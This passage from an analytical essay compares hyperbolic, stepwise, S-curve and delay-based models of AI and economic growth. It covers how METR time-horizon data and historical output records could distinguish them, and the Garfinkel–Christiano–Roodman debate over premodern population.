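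This is a jump between two steady growth rates, as in Hanson's history, but a feedback loop produces it. The climb in the middle looks like the single accelerating curve. Fitting $dA/dt = kA^r$ to that climb would give an $r$ of about 1.15 and predict a singularity in about ten years. So the accelerating and stepwise pictures can both describe the same trajectory, which ends as an ordinary S-curve.

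The loop also gives a reason for the size of the jump, which Hanson could only extrapolate from earlier jumps. If the gain per generation stays the same, growth speeds up by the same factor that the generation time falls. A six-month generation would have to shrink to about three days for a 60-fold jump, and to about 18 hours for a 250-fold one. However, Hanson's figures are for world output, while $A$ is AI capability, so a jump in one need not bring an equal jump in the other.

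The fixed percentage gain is the weakest part of the four-phase story. Ord calls it quite plausible but offers no data for it. If each generation adds a fixed amount instead, growth at machine speed is linear. If the percentage gain shrinks because research gets harder, growth starts to slow as soon as the generation time stops falling. If the percentage gain rises with capability, as in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, growth stays super-exponential even with a constant generation time, and there is no steady phase at machine speed.

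The plateau could also come early. Ord notes that silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data each have their own limits, possibly well below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord also does not present the full sequence as the likely outcome. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion at all.

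### Do overlapping improvements make the loop continuous?

The theorem assumes that each generation begins when the last one ends, but in real AI research many teams and AI agents work on chips, data and training methods at once, and small improvements arrive all the time. The gap between one improvement and the next could shrink towards zero even if no single project got any faster. In that case the smooth equation, with its singularity, might be the better model.

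*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models this case. Ideas arrive at random, each one multiplies capability by some factor, and higher capability makes the next idea arrive sooner. In one example, $r$ is 1.39 and the initial growth rate is equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, so the smooth equation diverges after 16.7 months. If each idea improves capability by 1%, the random process also diverges after 16.7 months on average, and 90% of the time between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each idea doubles capability, the average is 19 months and the corresponding range is 10 to 32. In this model, many small improvements behave like the smooth equation, including its singularity.

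But that model assumes each idea immediately helps produce the next, so the gap between arrivals equals the generation time. When research projects overlap, the gap can be much shorter than the generation time. Similarly, about four babies are born every second worldwide, but a human generation takes decades.

Ord's delay equation handles the overlapping case. Capability grows smoothly, but its growth depends on how capable the systems were one generation time $T$ ago:

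$$\frac{dA}{dt}(t) = f\big(A(t-T)\big)$$

If $T$ is three months, growth over the next three months depends only on the values of $A$ over the past three. Those values are all finite, so $A$ can gain only a finite amount, and the same reasoning applies to every later three-month period. No singularity occurs, even though the curve has no steps. If $T$ shrinks to zero fast enough, a singularity does occur.

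Li and colleagues proved a version of this that also allows for research getting harder as capability rises. They assumed that a new idea adds to the research workforce only after a delay. Any fixed delay removes the singularity, whatever the exponent, even when ideas arrive at random. In their smooth example with a three-month delay, the logarithm of $A$ eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so $A$ grows double-exponentially.

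So the delay equation answers the objection, provided that all of the feedback passes through the delay. Li and colleagues point out that their proof does not cover systems that also have an instantaneous channel, and adding even a tiny undelayed term such as $0.001A^2$ to the equation brings the singularity back. Nothing physical is truly instantaneous, so Ord's conclusion still holds in the strict sense. In practice, though, a loop that takes seconds and never runs out of improvements would be close enough to instantaneous. Ord's argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that the fast loops run out, which rests more on judgement than on evidence.

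The theorem is also less reassuring when the minimum is lower. If the minimum in the four-phase example is one hour instead of one month, the trajectory follows the divergent path until about ten hours before the singularity. By then $A$ has risen by a factor of about $10^{26}$.

Even a long delay need not make change slow. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, built a delayed model around a reproduction number $R$, similar to the one for epidemics. It divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When $R$ is above 1, the effect of a small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. More researchers or computers can speed this up only so far, because the growth rate of that effect cannot exceed

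$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the delay. At this limit each cycle multiplies the effect by $R$, and only a shorter cycle can make it faster.

In Burtsev's simulations, the delay is half a year and current methods have a ceiling. Without feedback, going from 50% to 80% of that ceiling takes 72 years. With the strongest feedback, it takes 0.45 years, which is less than one cycle, because the improvements already under way are large enough to reach 80%. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths for illustration, so the times are not forecasts. With the weakest feedback, $R$ never reaches 1. In the runs where $R$ rises above 1, the growing difficulty of research eventually brings it back below 1 and ends the episode, though a breakthrough that raised the ceiling could start another. A series of these episodes would look much like the stacked S-curves of the previous section.

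Ord adds that AI research could become dangerously fast even if its growth curve kept the same shape. If AI merely made research ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### The same condition without the delay

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) contains the integral condition under its mathematical name, the Osgood condition, and was published nine months before Ord's version. Jafari and colleagues use the condition both to show that growth diverges and to rule divergence out. If capability $A$ always grows at a rate of at least $aA^p$, with $a$ positive and $p$ above 1, it diverges no later than the hyperbola given by $dA/dt = aA^p$.

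If the growth rate of $A$ never exceeds some function of $A$ whose reciprocal has an infinite integral, $A$ cannot diverge in finite time. Both papers therefore treat a growth rate of $A\ln A$ as non-divergent.

Like Ord, Jafari and colleagues start from separate updates, but they get their continuous model by letting the interval between updates shrink to zero, which Ord doubts is possible. They leave delays to future work. Adding a delay does not affect their conditions for ruling out a singularity, because it can only slow growth when more capable systems make faster progress. However, their conditions for producing a singularity no longer hold, since $p$ above 1 is not enough once the loop has a minimum duration.

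They also translate limits on power, cooling and memory bandwidth into limits on growth. In their model, a finite electricity supply prevents divergence only if the use AI makes of each unit of processing improves slowly enough. If it improves faster, the AI's capability could still diverge on the same electricity supply.

One of the paper's worked cases seems to be wrong. It assumes that investment capital grows hyperbolically and pays for computing power, while capability's feedback on itself is at most proportional to its level. The paper concludes that capability outgrows every exponential but stays finite. But capital reaches infinity at a finite date, and under the paper's assumptions it supplies an infinite total input to AI research by then. With proportional feedback, capability grows at least as fast as the exponential of that total, so it diverges no later than capital does.

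## What each model predicts and which measurements could separate them

The four models fit much of the same historical data, so another good fit to the level of output or AI capability will not distinguish between them. They differ more in how the growth rate changes and in how the process behind the growth works.

| Measurement | Single hyperbola | Growth modes | Bursts and plateaus | Super-exponential without a singularity |
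|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate plotted against level | Rises by the same percentage with every doubling | Flat for many doublings, then jumps | Falls as each ceiling gets near, recovers with the next burst | Rises, usually by a smaller percentage with each doubling |
| Errors from forecasting with a hyperbola | Small, on both sides | Actual level too low within a mode, too high during a jump | Actual level further and further below as a burst fades | Actual level close at first, then far below |
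| Parts against the whole | Parts feed one another and speed up together | A small sector already grows at about the future rate | Each method levels off, and new ones keep the total rising | Parts speed up together |
| Generation time | Shrinks towards zero, fast enough to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time | Can shorten at a jump, then stays the same | Matters less than the wait for the next breakthrough | Has a minimum, or shrinks too slowly |
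| What follows a speed-up | Another one, sooner | Many doublings at the new steady rate | A slowdown, then a plateau | More speed-ups with no final date, or steady growth at machine speed |

The row on errors supposes that a forecaster keeps fitting a hyperbola to the data so far and predicting the next reading.

### Eight doublings

The sharpest contrast is between the single hyperbola and Hanson's growth modes. A hyperbola's growth rate is proportional to $A^{r-1}$, and the preferred fit to GWP since 10,000 BCE puts $r - 1$ at 0.55. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46, and eight doublings multiply it by

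$$2^{0.55 \times 8} \approx 21$$

In Hanson's preferred model, output also doubles about eight times within a mode (8.9 times for hunting and 7.6 for farming), but the growth rate stays constant within each mode. It jumps 246-fold at the start of farming and 144-fold at the start of industry.

The hyperbola and Hanson's model are easiest to tell apart in the middle of a mode. After four doublings within a mode, growth should be 4.6 times as fast under the hyperbola and no faster under Hanson's model. Sparse data that span several modes are less useful, because a straight line fitted to growth rates that rise in steps also slopes upwards.

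A double exponential is harder to separate from the hyperbola. If both start with the same slope of 0.55, the first doubling raises the growth rate by 38% for the double exponential and 46% for the hyperbola. The gap is wide only after eight doublings, when the growth rate is 4 times its starting value for the double exponential and 21 times for the hyperbola. An S-curve looks like a growth mode for most of its rise. If its ceiling is eight doublings above the start, the growth rate has dropped by only 6% after four doublings and by half after seven.

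Starting from GWP growth of 3.7% a year, four doublings take 38 years on the hyperbola and 75 years if the growth rate stays constant. AI would give a much quicker test. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis of METR's results, estimates that time horizons double about every 4.3 months, so eight doublings would take less than three years. However, the exponent of 0.55 comes from world output, and AI capability may have a different one.

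### Parts, generation times and speed-ups

Hanson's model predicts a small, fast-growing sector before each jump. Most fast-growing sectors grow more slowly as they get larger, so the test is whether a sector keeps its growth rate as its share of the economy rises.

In the S-curve model, Ge and colleagues treat AI capability as a product of components, such as the base model and its reasoning training, each of which follows an S-curve. They prove that the product keeps rising until the last component levels off, so an observer could mistake its growth for exponential. But the growth rate falls in steps. With three equal components that level off at different times, it goes from three units to two, then one, then zero. A long enough series of capability measurements would show this decline, unless new components kept arriving, as in Kurzweil's stacked S-curves. In that case, the levelling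 off would be visible only in separate measurements of each component.

Generation time needs to be measured separately, because a loop with a fixed generation time can look as if it will diverge even though it never does. If each generation adds $e^A$ to capability, the average growth rate is roughly proportional to $A$, as it is for a hyperbola with $r = 2$. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers. The gap between product releases is a poor substitute, because companies work on several models at once.

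The models also differ in what they predict after a speed-up. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. All four models allow one such doubling of the growth rate. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), what comes next depends on whether the acceleration compounds. On a hyperbola with $r = 1.55$, the growth rate would double again by the time capability had risen another 3.5-fold. In a growth mode like Hanson's, it would not change again until capability had risen some 200-fold or more, and on an S-curve it would fall.

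### Regressing the growth rate on the level

The most direct test is to calculate the growth rate between each pair of neighbouring readings and plot its logarithm against the logarithm of the level. The slope of the best-fitting line estimates $r - 1$. A flat line means exponential growth, and a staircase suggests growth modes. Hanson plotted growth rate against level partly because this does not require choosing a reference date, unlike plots that count backwards from a doomsday.

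The method is very sensitive to noise. If a quantity grows 3% a year and each annual reading has a typical error of 5%, the calculated growth rates will typically be off by 7 percentage points, more than twice the growth itself. Readings 20 years apart reduce the error to about 0.35 points. But long gaps hide detail, and a whole transition can take place within one.

Measurement errors can also tilt the line. If one reading is too low by chance, the growth calculated after it will be too high. Plotting growth against the level at the start of each interval therefore makes growth at low levels look too fast, and acceleration look weaker than it is. Plotting against the level at the end has the opposite effect. Using the midpoint largely avoids the problem if the errors in the two readings are about equally large.

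A short series of measurements can rule out strong acceleration but not weak acceleration. Suppose 15 AI models are spread evenly over three years, with time horizons that double every 4.3 months on average and a typical error of about a third in each reading. For the acceleration to be twice its margin of error, the doubling time would have to shrink from about 6.3 months to 3.3, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 1.11. An $r$ of 1.55 would be obvious, but an $r$ of 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from steady growth, even though its curve would reach infinity less than four years after the last reading.

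### Testing for a break

A test for a break in trend fits one line to the whole series, then fits two lines, one before a chosen date and one after, with or without a jump between them. If the two lines reduce the errors by more than chance would explain, the test detects a break.

The first problem in testing for a break is choosing the date. If there is no break, a test at one fixed date gives a false alarm 5% of the time under the usual standard. Testing 20 dates and keeping the best result would raise that to 64% if the tests were independent. Tests at nearby dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Researchers can correct for this with a stricter standard, but a short series will rarely meet it.

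A smooth hyperbola can look like two growth modes with a break between them. It curves upwards on a logarithmic scale, so two straight lines always fit it better than one. Two exponentials therefore have to fit the data better than a smooth curve with a rising growth rate, not just better than a single exponential, to count as evidence for growth modes.

Even a real break can take more than one form. METR's graph of capability scores for Anthropic's models can be read as a change of slope, but dprkay (2026), in the forum comments *dprkay's Shortform*, prefers a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump would add to capability once, while a steeper slope would add more every month, so the two readings soon lead to different forecasts.

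### Penalties for extra parameters

A model with more adjustable numbers can nearly always fit the past more closely, even if the extra numbers only follow noise. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters, and $L$ is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. Lower scores are better. An extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable. Other criteria penalize extra parameters more heavily, particularly when there are many readings.

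Short series need a larger penalty. The standard small-sample correction adds $2k(k+1)/(n-k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of readings. With 15 readings, the total penalty is about 8 for a model with three parameters and 40 for one with eight. Even a true model with several growth modes would need an extremely good fit to overcome the larger penalty, so failing to find several modes in 15 readings is weak evidence against them.

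The formula can mislead in the other direction if it counts the same information twice. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, in which each AI attempts the same task several times. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so repeated attempts add much less information than independent ones would. Historical population estimates copied from one another cause the same problem.

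The penalty also doesn't account for choices that researchers make before fitting. Someone who sees three eras in a graph and then fits a three-era model has already used the data to choose the number of eras.

### Runs of errors in one direction

If a model is right, its forecasts should be too high about as often as too low, in no particular order. A long run of errors on one side suggests that the model's growth curve has the wrong shape.

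Roodman turned this into a test for GWP. For each date, he fitted his model only to earlier data, simulated many possible paths to that date and calculated what percentage of the simulated values were below the actual one. If the model were right, the 14 percentages should have been spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no link between one and the next. Instead, they clustered high in the nineteenth century and low in recent decades. Each forecast starts from the latest actual level, so a past disaster does not count as a new error in every later forecast.

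Short runs of errors in the same direction are more common than people expect. If a perfect model makes 14 forecasts, there is a 62% chance that at least four outcomes in a row will fall on the same side of its median. Checking the size of the errors as well as their direction helps, because the chance of three outcomes in a row above the model's 90th percentile is only about 1% over the same 14 forecasts.

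### Forecasts on data held back

The strongest protection against overfitting is to fit a model to some of the data and score it on the rest. A common measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and on average forecasters do best by giving the probabilities they actually believe.

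Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. Each family had to stay in one group, because a model fitted to some of a family's tasks would have an unfair advantage in predicting the rest. Their method predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's. The test did not cover predictions about future AI systems, since every AI appeared in both the data used for fitting and the data held out.

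*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows how little such scores help in forecasting. It compares four curves for AI ability over time: steady growth, two accelerating curves and an S-curve. All four scored about the same on an estimate of how well each predicts results left out one at a time. Yet steady growth puts a 125-year time horizon in July 2032 on average, one accelerating curve puts it in December 2029, and the S-curve almost never reaches even one month. The reanalysis also tried a curve with a singularity, but the data contained almost no information about its date, so the estimate hardly moved from the range assumed at the start.

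Researchers should compare growth curves by fitting them to earlier readings and checking their predictions against the latest ones. This test fails if the curves have not yet diverged. Ge and colleagues' model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about July 2026, so data from before then would barely have distinguished them.

### Growth on one scale and not on another

All these tests assume a suitable measure of capability, and changing the measure can change the shape of growth. Ord traces the case of chess, mentioned earlier, to the model behind Elo ratings. It gives each player a strength $s$, so that the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. The rating is a logarithm of strength:

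$$\text{rating} = 400\log_{10}s + \text{constant}$$

A steady gain of 50 Elo points a year raises a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by a third every year, so the odds double about every 2.4 years. The same progress can equally be called linear, when measured in Elo points, or exponential, when measured in odds.

AI researchers face the same choice. Item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates an ability for each AI and a difficulty for each task. The difference between the two determines the logarithm of the odds of success, so a steady rise in ability is again an exponential rise in the odds. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this kind of method. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the zero and the unit of their difficulty scale are arbitrary.

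The returns exponent depends on the scale as well. Suppose $A$ follows $dA/dt = kA^r$, and someone reports $C = A^p$ instead, with $p$ above zero. Then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = pk\,C^{\,1+(r-1)/p}$$

so squaring a measure halves $r - 1$. An exponent of 1.55 becomes 1.275 with no change in the world. This makes it risky to compare exponents from population, output and AI scores. The date of the singularity stays the same, however, and an $r$ above 1 stays above 1.

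Logarithms change more. If $A$ grows as a double exponential, its logarithm grows as an ordinary exponential, so the super-exponential growth disappears. But taking logarithms cannot remove a singularity. When $dA/dt = kA^2$ and $B = \ln A$,

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = ke^B$$

and $B$ goes to infinity on the same date as $A$, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Ord concludes that whether growth diverges depends much less on the choice of measure than whether it is super-exponential. In practice the logarithm makes the approach harder to see. If $A$ starts at 1, it has reached 100 when 1% of the time is left, while its logarithm is only 4.6.

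### Infinite scores and top scores

Some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. One is the mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI makes ten mistakes per 100 hours of work, and the number falls by two each year. Its mean time between failures rises from 10 hours to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, then becomes infinite in the fifth year. This is an exact hyperbola with $r = 2$, but the AI has only reached 100% reliability on those tasks.

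Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where an early description had a singularity that later proved to be a product of the coordinates. METR's time horizon may behave similarly. METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument that an AI with general human-level ability would have an infinite time horizon, in which case time horizons must eventually grow super-exponentially, but adds that there is little data on how sharply they would accelerate. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR measures, at any length, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

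The time horizon can also grow faster because of the tasks used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. An AI that improves steadily will pass through this range quickly, and its time horizon will rise sharply. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. On a graph of time horizons, this could look like a jump between growth modes. Difficulty might also rise unevenly among longer tasks, where measurement is weakest. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

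Some errors shift the measured time horizons without changing the shape of their growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The growth rate stays the same if an error multiplies every reading by the same factor, but changes if the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of the second kind of error, that METR's harder tasks had stronger human testers.

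Tests with a top score have the opposite problem, because they produce an S-curve even when ability keeps growing without a slowdown. Suppose the logarithm of an AI's odds of success rises by one unit every year. If its score starts at 2%, it then rises to 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The inflection point comes at 50%, so its timing depends on how hard the test is and isn't evidence of a limit on AI. If ability grew hyperbolically, the score would still level off at 100%, only sooner. Researchers can avoid this by adding harder tasks, but these are difficult to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

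### What a finite stretch of data can settle

Ord shows that measurements over a finite range can neither prove nor exclude a singularity unless one assumes a formula for growth outside that range. This limit applies even to a perfect measure with no errors. A singularity occurs only if the total time needed to climb through every level up to infinity is finite, and no data set covers every level.

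Suppose a quantity grows 3% a year until it reaches 1,000 times its starting level, which takes 230 years. After that, it could continue at 3% forever, or its growth rate could start rising in proportion to its size, as it does when $r = 2$. In the second case, it would go to infinity 33 years later. No measurement from the first 230 years could distinguish these two cases. A quantity could also follow a hyperbola exactly for a thousandfold rise and then settle into steady growth.

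Real measurements of AI capability are too rough to reliably distinguish models close to the borderline. Growth at a rate of $kA\ln A$ doesn't diverge in finite time, but growth at $kA(\ln A)^{1.1}$ does. In the earlier example, the double exponential's proportional growth rate rose about 4.1-fold over eight doublings. With the power of 1.1, it would rise about 4.7-fold.

A finite series of measurements can still refute a particular curve, as population data refuted the doomsday equation. Ord also counts an $r$ above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion and an $r$ below 1 as limited evidence against one. He recommends tracking how $r$ changes as capability rises, because an $r$ that keeps falling towards 1 suggests a different future from one that holds steady.

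Evidence about the loop can partly replace the missing formula. If engineers could show that every route to better AI takes at least a month, a singularity would be impossible, however fast growth had been so far. They could not show this from records of past generation times alone, because the loop might still get shorter. They would have to argue from what slows each step, such as the time needed to train a model or build a chip factory.

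## Whether human history shows one curve or several breaks

Two periods matter most for choosing between these models. The first runs from the start of farming to about 1700. Growth should have sped up throughout this period if it followed a hyperbola, and stayed roughly steady if Hanson is right, but the data are very poor. The second is the three centuries since, when growth certainly sped up and later slowed. No simple model fits this second period well.

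### Roodman's forecasts from 1600 to 2019

Roodman forecast each reading of gross world product using only the earlier readings, and the errors came in two long runs. Output in 1820, at $741 billion, was higher than about 95% of the values the model simulated from data up to 1700. The 1870 and 1913 readings were also above the 90th percentile of their forecasts, and all four readings from 1990 onwards were low relative to their forecasts.

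Each forecast starts from the latest actual level, so unusually fast growth by chance in the century before 1820 cannot explain the high readings for 1870 and 1913. Three very high readings in a row suggest that something outside the model raised growth for over a century, and the low readings since 1990 suggest that something has been slowing it.

Roodman found that the pattern remains when the model is fitted to all the data up to 2019. The observed values still move up within their predicted ranges from 1820 to 1913 and move steadily down within them from 1960.

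The AI researcher Paul Christiano prefers a single curve but accepts that its errors are correlated over time. Good institutions or a productive area of technology can last for generations, so he would let shocks persist instead of dividing history into eras. That would repair the model, but a shock that lifts growth for a century is hard to tell apart from a new growth mode, so the two views start to differ mainly in name.

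The fourteen forecasts cannot test whether farming was a break, because they begin in 1600. The fitting procedure often fails with less data. A fit to the last million years gives a hint. Starting from output in 1 million BCE, it gives a 97.8% chance that the economy never takes off, and only one of 99 simulated histories explodes. Roodman suggests that either humanity was very lucky, and only a lucky species could be around to ask, or the model leaves out too much, such as the arrival of language. Roodman's preferred fit starts in 10,000 BCE partly to avoid that break.

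### Garfinkel's search for acceleration before 1700

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, asked whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. Kremer's theory, in which more people have more ideas, predicts that it was. If growth instead changed suddenly around the industrial revolution, it need not have been accelerating before then.

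The sources are thin. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Many other figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane calls the usual estimates for years before 1500 little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so using those figures to study the economy is partly circular.

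Garfinkel still regressed the growth rate of population on its level. The fitted exponent, $b$, is the same quantity as Roodman's $B$. It is 0 for exponential growth and 1 in Kremer's simplest model. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for $b$ ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes steady exponential growth and excludes Kremer's value.

The result depends on how much weight each reading gets. When Garfinkel gave more weight to readings that cover longer intervals, $b$ was significantly above zero for most end dates, but mostly because of a single reading, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without it, $b$ was not significantly above zero for end dates before roughly the industrial revolution. That interval contains the early spread of farming, which Hanson's model treats as a jump.

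Including the years after 1700 does not settle the question either. Garfinkel points out that the regression would also give a $b$ above zero if population had been flat until 1700 and then grown 2% a year. A positive $b$ would therefore show that the growth rate had increased, but not whether it rose gradually or all at once.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence of population growth. Researchers count the charcoal, bones and other remains that radiocarbon dating assigns to each period, and use the counts as a rough guide to how many people lived in a region. Many of these series show a sharp burst of growth followed by a flat or falling population, which looks more like an S-curve than a hyperbola. The papers often link the burst to the start of intensive agriculture. But the bursts come at different times in different places, and Christiano suspected that researchers were placing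 that start wherever the numbers began to rise. Garfinkel, who relied on published graphs without reanalysing the data, was unsure whether Christiano was right. He gave a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data provide almost no evidence on the question.

Genetic data fared worse. A commenter on Garfinkel's review explained that geneticists estimate the *effective* population size, which depends on genetic diversity and can fall while the number of people rises. A growing tribe that wipes out its neighbours, for example, reduces diversity. Garfinkel agreed that such estimates probably cannot show how total population grew. This is also a problem for Hanson's hunting mode, which is based almost entirely on two genetic estimates.

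### One uncertain number

Christiano's reply shows how much depends on the population at the time of Christ. Suppose it grew fivefold between then and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years. It would have risen by a factor of

$$5^{10{,}000/1{,}700} \approx 13{,}000$$

before the year 1. Starting from 4 million people, that gives about 52 billion, which is absurd, so growth must have sped up. But suppose the early figure is too low and population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500. The same calculation then gives a hundredfold rise before the year 1, to 400 million, which is no longer absurd.

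A smaller error is enough to make the acceleration disappear. If the population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 190 million in the year 1 and 490 million in 1500, the doubling time fell from about 1,800 years in the first period to 1,100 in the second. If the middle figure were 265 million instead, the doubling time would be about 1,700 years in both. That 40% error is within the uncertainty range of plus or minus 75% that Roodman uses for the year 1.

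Christiano accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for the single curve and left everyone closer to their initial views, but he did not think it favoured separate eras.

### Where to start from

So the argument turned to which model was more plausible before looking at the data. Christiano favored a single noisy hyperbola because it is simpler than three exponentials with two transitions. Roodman's hyperbola has four adjustable numbers, while Hanson's preferred version of the exponential model has eight. The extra numbers help the model fit the past, but they also make each particular setting less likely to begin with. Christiano added that three plain exponentials are a terrible fit to the data after 1500, which are the best available. He also thought that people take the three eras seriously only because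 of folk history, which is no more reliable than the population guesses.

Garfinkel replied that historians' accounts rest on more than estimates of output. Before industrialisation, nearly all energy came from plants, through food, fodder or firewood, and most people were farmers who could not read. Organised research hardly existed. It would be surprising if one equation with fixed parameters described both that economy and the modern one. He thinks the shape of growth after 1500 does little to settle the question, because a change that spreads unevenly around the world over several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. Potatoes and maize also arrived from the Americas in this period, which was a chance event.

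Christiano objected that if many of the listed differences mattered and each changed at its own time, growth would have risen smoothly. A sudden break requires them to change together, and nobody had a convincing reason why they would. Garfinkel answered that they did change within a few centuries, and that one can believe this without being able to explain it.

Around 1700, China had perhaps thirty times as many people as Britain and similar technology, so a theory in which people produce ideas would seem to favour China. Its population then more than doubled in a century, which Christiano first took as a sign that China was accelerating too and might have industrialised soon after Europe. Garfinkel attributed the surge mostly to American crops, which grow on land unsuited to rice or wheat, and to wider trade. By one set of estimates, Chinese income per head fell by about a quarter between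 1600 and 1840, while the industrial part of the economy shrank by half. Christiano conceded that the surge sounded like a blip, but saw the gap between Britain and China as ordinary noise, since differences of a few centuries are normal in Roodman's model.

I think Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the mechanism. Kremer's loop of people and ideas would not lead us to expect a population boom that leaves people poorer and industry smaller, even though such a boom raises the world total as a hyperbola requires.

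### Any exponent above zero

Roodman replied that Garfinkel's review mostly tested the wrong value of $B$. Growth diverges for any $B$ above zero, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55, so rejecting Kremer's value of 1 does not rule out a singularity.

Garfinkel accepted the criticism, which changes what the regression shows. The upper end of the interval from −0.2 to 0.5 is almost as high as Roodman's estimate for output and about equal to his estimate for population. The premodern data therefore cannot reliably distinguish steady growth from the kind of hyperbola Roodman proposes.

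Roodman also complained that much of this debate lacks a definite model of the errors. Without one, someone can draw any curve through the data and attribute the gaps to noise. Comparing curves properly requires saying in advance how the noise behaves. He objected to Hanson's sum of exponentials because, read literally, it implies that the beginnings of every later revolution were already growing among our ancestors two million years ago. Yet he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are over.

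### British growth before the factories

Britain has better records than the world as a whole, and the forecaster Ege Erdil debated them with Christiano in a later online exchange. Erdil thought history plainly shows sudden changes. He said that a hyperbola cannot easily explain two centuries of roughly constant growth in British and American income per head, and that Roodman's forecasts had failed in just the way one would expect if the industrial period were a separate era.

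Christiano disputed that the growth rate was constant. British income per head rose from about £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, so its growth rate was about twice as high in the second century as in the first. Hyperbolic growth would have made it more like four times as high, so neither a hyperbola nor a constant rate fits these figures.

He then cited estimates of total British output, which grew 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and about 2% a year from then until the early 1900s. The first figure is hard to reconcile with a clean break. It implies a doubling time of about 115 years, about an eighth of that in Hanson's farming mode, and this growth was under way centuries before the steam engine had much effect. It is therefore unclear whether the industrial era had begun by 1476.

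Erdil dated the start of the change to the first half of the seventeenth century and its end to about 1815. Part of his evidence was a sharp turn in income per head in the mid-1600s, but he admitted that this turn did not appear in total output and might only reflect the English Civil War. He agreed that the output figures were evidence against a sudden break and for a smoother curve, such as a hyperbola, and said the picture was less clear than he had thought. He still did not trust the hyperbola to forecast the next acceleration.

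He may have conceded too much, because 1476 is a misleading place to start. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, reconstructed English productivity from 1250 to 1870, using the plague to separate real progress from recovery. With a fixed amount of land, wages depend on productivity and on the number of workers:

$$w = \text{constant} + a - \alpha l$$

Here $w$, $a$ and $l$ are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and labour, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly extra workers push wages down. If productivity does not change, a fall in population raises wages and a recovery lowers them along the same line.

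England followed this pattern for three centuries. Its population halved between 1300 and 1450 and wages rose, then population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. After that, population and wages began to rise together, which requires higher productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

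Some of England's growth after 1476 was therefore recovery from the plague. At 0.6% a year, output rises about sixfold by 1781. The return to the medieval population level accounts for at most a doubling, which leaves at least a threefold rise, nearly all of it after 1600. Measured from one population peak to the next, English growth was about zero from 1300 to 1600 and at least 0.6% a year afterwards, which looks much more like a break than the average from 1476 does.

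However, the method makes breaks easier to find. It allows productivity growth to change exactly twice, once in 1810 and once at a date between 1550 and 1800 estimated from the data, so a gradual acceleration would also appear as steps. The best estimate of productivity growth before 1600 is zero, but the margin of error includes the very slow growth that Kremer's figures imply for 1200 to 1500.

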